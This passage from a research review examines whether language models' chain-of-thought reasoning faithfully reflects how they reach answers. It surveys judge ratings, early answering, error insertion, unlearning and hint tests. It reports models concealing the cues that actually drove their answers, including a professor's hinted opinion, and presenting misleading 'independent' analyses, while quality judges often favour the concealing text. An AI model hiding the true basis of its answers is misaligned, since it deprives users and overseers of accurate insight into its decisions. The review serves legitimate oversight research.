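The results on missing steps are more relevant to unfaithfulness, since skipped steps were its most common sign in FaithCoT-Bench. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, or six steps from a typical solution of 13. They asked the judges to rate how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 to 4. After the largest deletions, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are present. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could also see the original solution and the list of deleted steps.

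Those reference ratings come from a language model, and some of the deleted steps may have been dispensable. But the judges' ratings also agreed only weakly with the reference ratings on which solutions were more complete (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.33). A correctness score would probably be at least as lenient, because deleting a step leaves the remaining statements true. Scoring step by step might help if the verifier detects that the next step no longer follows, but a strong verifier may fill in the missing step itself.

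### The missing direct test

Searches found no study that compares the probability of "(A) correct" with labels of faithfulness. The closest results come from judges that answer a different question or give a rating instead of a probability.

One set of labelled cases is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's impression of what the generator did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave three reasoning models exam questions with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and kept the cases where the cue changed the answer. They then sampled more responses and paired one that admitted the cue's influence with one that gave the same answer without admitting it. GPT-4o rated each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that didn't admit the cue's influence scored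 higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the reasoning model.

One example asks which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The right answer is Mississippian, but the professor thinks it is Hohokam. One response says that Mississippian seems to fit best but that the professor's choice should be respected. The other says only that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds. The second response reads better but doesn't indicate where its answer came from.

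A correctness score might not show the same preference. A verifier that is accurate on the subject could score the false statement about the Hohokam lower than the open deference to the professor, while a less accurate one might do the opposite. Length may also have influenced the result, since the response that hid the cue was the shorter one in 69% to 82% of cases. Still, the result shows that a quality rating can favour unfaithful text even when both responses give the same final answer.

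A proper test of the correctness score would be easy to run, because the labelled chains in FaithCoT-Bench are public and scoring each one takes a single token from an open model. The test would need to compute AUROC separately for correct and wrong answers, because otherwise a score that only recognised wrong answers could reach about 0.70. Testing on one collection wouldn't be enough. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) moved five existing types of faithfulness detector to other subjects, models or languages, and each lost at least 0.15 in AUROC.

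Labels based on the generator's behaviour would be better still. Angdembay and colleagues made a set of chains labelled this way, using two of the open models from the benchmark. When a model got a mathematics problem wrong, they asked again with a hint that gave the right answer, and kept the new chain if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared the resulting 185 chains from Llama and 70 from Qwen with chains in which the models had solved a problem unaided. Every chain in both groups ends in a correct answer, so a score can't separate the groups by whether the answer is right.

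They didn't test a correctness score or a judge on these chains, but they did train classifiers on the text. A classifier using simple style features had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen, and one using a language model's representation of the text had 0.61 and 0.75. Probes on the models' activations did better, with 0.75 and 0.84. Some of this success comes from differences between the problems, because the hinted ones were harder on average, and a probe given only the question reached about 0.65 for both models. The labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of its hinted problems when it retried them once without the hint, so some of those chains may not have depended on the hint. A correctness score would probably do no better than the text classifiers, because they were trained on labelled examples.

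## Testing whether the answer depended on the reasoning

Angdembay and colleagues labelled their hinted chains by what the generator did, not by how its text read. In several similar tests, a researcher changes the chain, the prompt or the model itself and checks whether the generator's answer changes too. Because these tests rerun the generator, they can distinguish two chains with identical text, which is impossible from the text alone.

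### Cutting the chain short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced many of the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, called early answering, they cut a chain off after each sentence and had the generator answer immediately. If the generator already gives its eventual answer after the first of five sentences, the other four probably made no difference. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the generator continue from there.

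Their generator was an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, and its chains were about four sentences long. The first two columns of figures show the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the points where they cut the chain or inserted the mistake:

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
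| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

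On school science questions, the generator's answer before any reasoning was nearly always the same as its final answer. The gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it. Chain of thought barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet answers there depended on the reasoning more than on any other set except algebra. Larger models depended on the reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, probably because a model that can already answer a question has little need to reason first.

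Much stronger models show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) applied early answering to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer, if any, the text of each partial chain had settled on. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the early answers often matched the final one from the start, well before the text revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the early answers and the answers Gemini identified both started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

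One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. A probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations predicted the model's final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. Every sentence of such reasoning could be true and get a high correctness score even if the answer didn't depend on it.

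*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning came after a trial answer first matched the final one. These percentages may overstate how much reasoning was unnecessary, because an early match can be a lucky guess, and a later check is useful even when it confirms the answer.

An early decision can also shape the chain. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain then often justified the new decision.

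### Mistakes, rewording and swaps

In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The generator correctly multiplied these and chose 7.2%. When a mistake inserted into the chain changed 24% to 20%, the generator got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, so the generator was using the chain. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. Had the generator picked the nearest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the reasoning would have wrongly appeared not to matter. Questions with free-form answers avoid this problem.

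Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests of other explanations for the benefit of reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed when a model reworded the start of each chain without seeing the question, which suggests that the exact wording wasn't carrying information a human reader would miss. Replacing the chain with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy. At least for this model, that counts against the idea that the extra text helps just by allowing more computation before the answer.

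*CASE* (2026) still uses early answering and dots among its main measures, and adds two swaps. Suppose the baker fills 4 trays instead of 3, which leaves 28 rolls instead of 16. The first swap keeps the original question but gives the generator the chain for 4 trays, so an answer of 28 shows that the generator followed the chain. The second swap keeps the original chain but changes the question to 4 trays, so an answer of 28 shows that the generator bypassed the chain and worked from the question.

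### One chain with a score of 0.95

Suppose a generator solves the original baker problem in two steps, "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 20 = 16", and a verifier gives the chain a correctness score of 0.95. A researcher then replaces the first step with "3 × 12 = 38" and lets the generator continue.

In one case, the generator writes "38 − 20 = 18" and answers 18. In the other, it still answers 16. The correctness score is 0.95 in both cases, because it belongs to the original chain, which is the same. The test result is new information, and it can be combined with the score:

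| Score | Answer after the inserted error | What the two results support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Changes | The steps are probably right, and the answer probably depended on the altered one |
| High | Stays the same | The steps are probably right, but the answer may not have needed them |
| Low | Changes | The chain probably contains a mistake, and the answer probably depended on the altered step |
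| Low | Stays the same | The chain probably contains a mistake, and the answer may have come from somewhere else |

A teacher who wants a correct solution to show a class can use either high-scoring chain, but someone investigating why a model gave its answer should be much more cautious about the chain whose answer stayed the same when a step was altered. If a chain has a low score and its answer changed, correcting the mistake may well correct the answer, provided that the altered step is the faulty one or depends on it.

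Even the best combination doesn't explain why the generator wrote the step. In the earlier shop discount example, a note in the prompt could determine which reading the generator chose, and the answer would still depend on the line it wrote.

A single rerun is also weak evidence, because a generator that samples its text can change its answer by chance. Sampling many continuations from both the original step and the altered one gives better evidence. If 90% of the continuations from the original step give the answer 16, but only 30% of those from the altered step do, the error has a clear effect.

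### What an unchanged answer can mean

After the inserted error "3 × 12 = 38", a generator could still reach 16 in two ways. It could openly correct the error by writing "wait, 3 × 12 is 36" and redo the subtraction, and the new chain may be faithful. Or it could write "38 − 20 = 16", which means the answer can't have come from the written arithmetic. A test that only compares answers would count both as unchanged, so someone should also read the continuation.

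*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates faithful from unfaithful recoveries and finds that conditions that made one kind more frequent made the other less frequent. Overall, recovery was more common when the error was large, when there was reason to expect errors, and when the right value appeared earlier in the text. A high overall recovery rate therefore doesn't show which kind is occurring.

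The generator may also be able to reach the answer another way, by reading in the question that there are 3 trays of 12 and multiplying them again without writing anything. Even so, the original step might have produced the original answer.

A changed answer is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. The generator may have had its answer before it wrote the chain, and then followed the altered text because the text contradicted that answer.

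Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a generator's answers depend on the chain. When an error is inserted, the generator repairs it in a fifth of these cases and changes its answer in the other 80%. It also changes 10% of the answers that don't depend on the chain. A changed answer then raises the probability of dependence from 70% to 95%, and an unchanged one lowers it to 34%. If the generator repairs half of the errors instead, a changed answer still raises the probability to 92%, but an unchanged one lowers it only to 56%. As models get better at catching mistakes, an unchanged answer therefore becomes weaker evidence that the answer didn't depend on the chain.

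### Removing a step from the model's weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove the knowledge in a reasoning step from the model's weights, because deleting the step from the text leaves that knowledge in the model. They train the model to make the step's content words less likely, then ask the question again without any chain of thought. They count the chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

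The training could simply damage the model, so the model was tested on other questions from the same dataset and on MMLU. About 95% or more of its answers to the other questions stayed the same, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

They compared unlearning with inserting mistakes, using four small models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, for example, unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 18%. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% and inserted mistakes changed 50%. The comparison may favour unlearning, because it is tried separately on every step, while the other method, as they describe it, puts a mistake in only one.

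Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons for an unchanged answer after unlearning: the unlearning failed, the model had several valid ways to reach the answer, or the chain of thought was unfaithful. They therefore treat their measured rates of faithfulness as a lower bound.

The model also writes no chain before or after the unlearning, so a changed answer shows that the answer relied on the knowledge the step expresses, but not that it relied on the written step. The method would be hard to apply to the baker problem because arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts, which is partly why Tutek and colleagues chose factual questions.

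They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The correlation between these ratings and the effect of unlearning the step was only 0.15, or 0.27 after they excluded steps whose unlearning made the answer more likely. A verifier's correctness score differs from a human rating of support, but both come from reading the step, and this result suggests that reading a step doesn't reliably show whether it mattered to the answer.

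### Planting a hint

Hint tests change the prompt instead of the chain. The researcher keeps the cases in which a hint changed the answer, then checks whether the chain acknowledges the hint, as Chua and Evans did with the professor's opinion.

Chen, Benton and others used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their hints included a supposed expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time. Boppana and colleagues cite the 2025 paper's finding that reinforcement learning at first made reasoning chains more faithful, but not fully faithful.

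The hints in these tests usually point to a wrong answer, because a correct hint would often leave the answer unchanged. The tests therefore leave out cases like the colleague's notes, where the generator could have worked out 408 without them. Angdembay and colleagues partly avoided the problem by giving correct hints only for questions that the model had just got wrong.

### Deciding whether a chain acknowledges the hint

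Someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint, and the choice matters a great deal. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had moved one of 12 open models to a wrong answer, and classified every chain in three ways. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models for the chains that the search missed. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of chains that each method counted as faithful:

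| Generator | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth with the panel to third with Sonnet. The 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is not directly comparable with these figures because the prompts and the model version also differed.

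The panel method and Sonnet disagreed most about chains where the hint was someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of them as faithful, and Sonnet 53.9%. Of the 2,034 chains, 883 passed only with the panel method and 2 only with Sonnet. A typical chain includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a supposedly independent analysis that also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the chain does not present the suggestion as a reason for choosing B.

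Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems better for judging what the answer was based on. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim of an independent analysis is probably misleading. But Sonnet's verdicts can be wrong too, and Young had no human labels to check them against.

The acknowledgement rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. A verifier that receives only the final answer would therefore miss about two-thirds of these acknowledgements on average, and all of them for gpt-oss-120b.

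### When a chain leaves the hint out

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) offers evidence for the objection that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In the main experiments, at least 80% of the chains in which a hint had changed the answer failed the hint test. Many of these chains passed other tests of whether the answer depended on the reasoning. In many settings, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer for more than 20% of them, and for up to 60%. For Llama-3.2-3B, making the model unlearn a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where that test could be applied.

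They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 chains. They take the increase as a sign that the single chains were merely incomplete. The increase is weak evidence for this, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples anyway. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%. For hints in metadata, more samples raised the chance only a little, as one would also expect if almost no chain mentions them.

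Their third argument separates two paths by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and chain. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but substituting the chain written under the hint raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Much of the hint's influence can therefore pass through the chain.

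Zaman and Srivastava found that a professor's opinion had an indirect effect on the answer, through the chain, in all three of their main models and on every set of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. This shows that the chains influenced the answers. However, Lanham and colleagues observed that chains usually end by stating or implying an answer. A chain that supports B will tend to make B more likely whatever led the generator to write it, so the effect doesn't show that the chain disclosed why it supported B.

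Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge also classified poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall against their own labels. When they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

### FACT-E

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes inserted errors part of the scoring. It splits a chain at some point and has a model write an alternative continuation with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a contradiction. A model then chooses the more logical continuation, and *F* is the share of comparisons in which it chooses the original. A model also judges whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and *C* is the average probability of "True", counting a verdict of "False" as zero. The final score is *F* × *C*. If the model chooses the original continuation at one of two split points and *C* is 0.95, the score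 is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

The comparison is meant to cancel a model's tendency to approve of its own writing, since a model wrote both continuations. In one example, a chain that contains the correct statement that 1 raised to any power is 1, but also an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of 0, scores 0.596. In a geometry problem, a correct solution scores 0.998, and one with the wrong formula for a sine scores 0.

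Sun and colleagues used the score to choose among sampled solutions from four models on three sets of questions. They tested a full version that splits the chain after every step, and a lighter one that checks three random points. Accuracy in percent on the MATH-500 competition problems was as follows:

| Generator | One chain | Majority vote | FACT-E, light | FACT-E, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
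| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.2 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 |

On average across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the light version beat the majority vote by 1.2 points and the full version by 0.8. The vote took three model calls per question, the light version took seven, and the full version took three per reasoning step plus one. When used as worked examples in prompts, the chosen chains gave the highest accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons.

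Two details of the printed prompts make the gains hard to interpret. The prompt for *C* includes the correct answer, which the description of the method omits. If the researchers used that prompt to choose among solutions, the method relied on information that a real user wouldn't have. The prompt for *F* always lists the original continuation as option A, so any bias toward the first option would raise the score.

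*F* measures validity, although Sun and colleagues call it a measure of "intra-chain faithfulness". The inserted errors test whether a model is more likely to answer "correct" for the original reasoning than for a flawed version, not whether the generator's answer changes. The generator that multiplied 17 by 24 and the one that copied 408 from the notes could therefore get the same score. To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, the researchers would have to insert only the faulty step, let the generator continue freely under its original prompt, and compare the answers.
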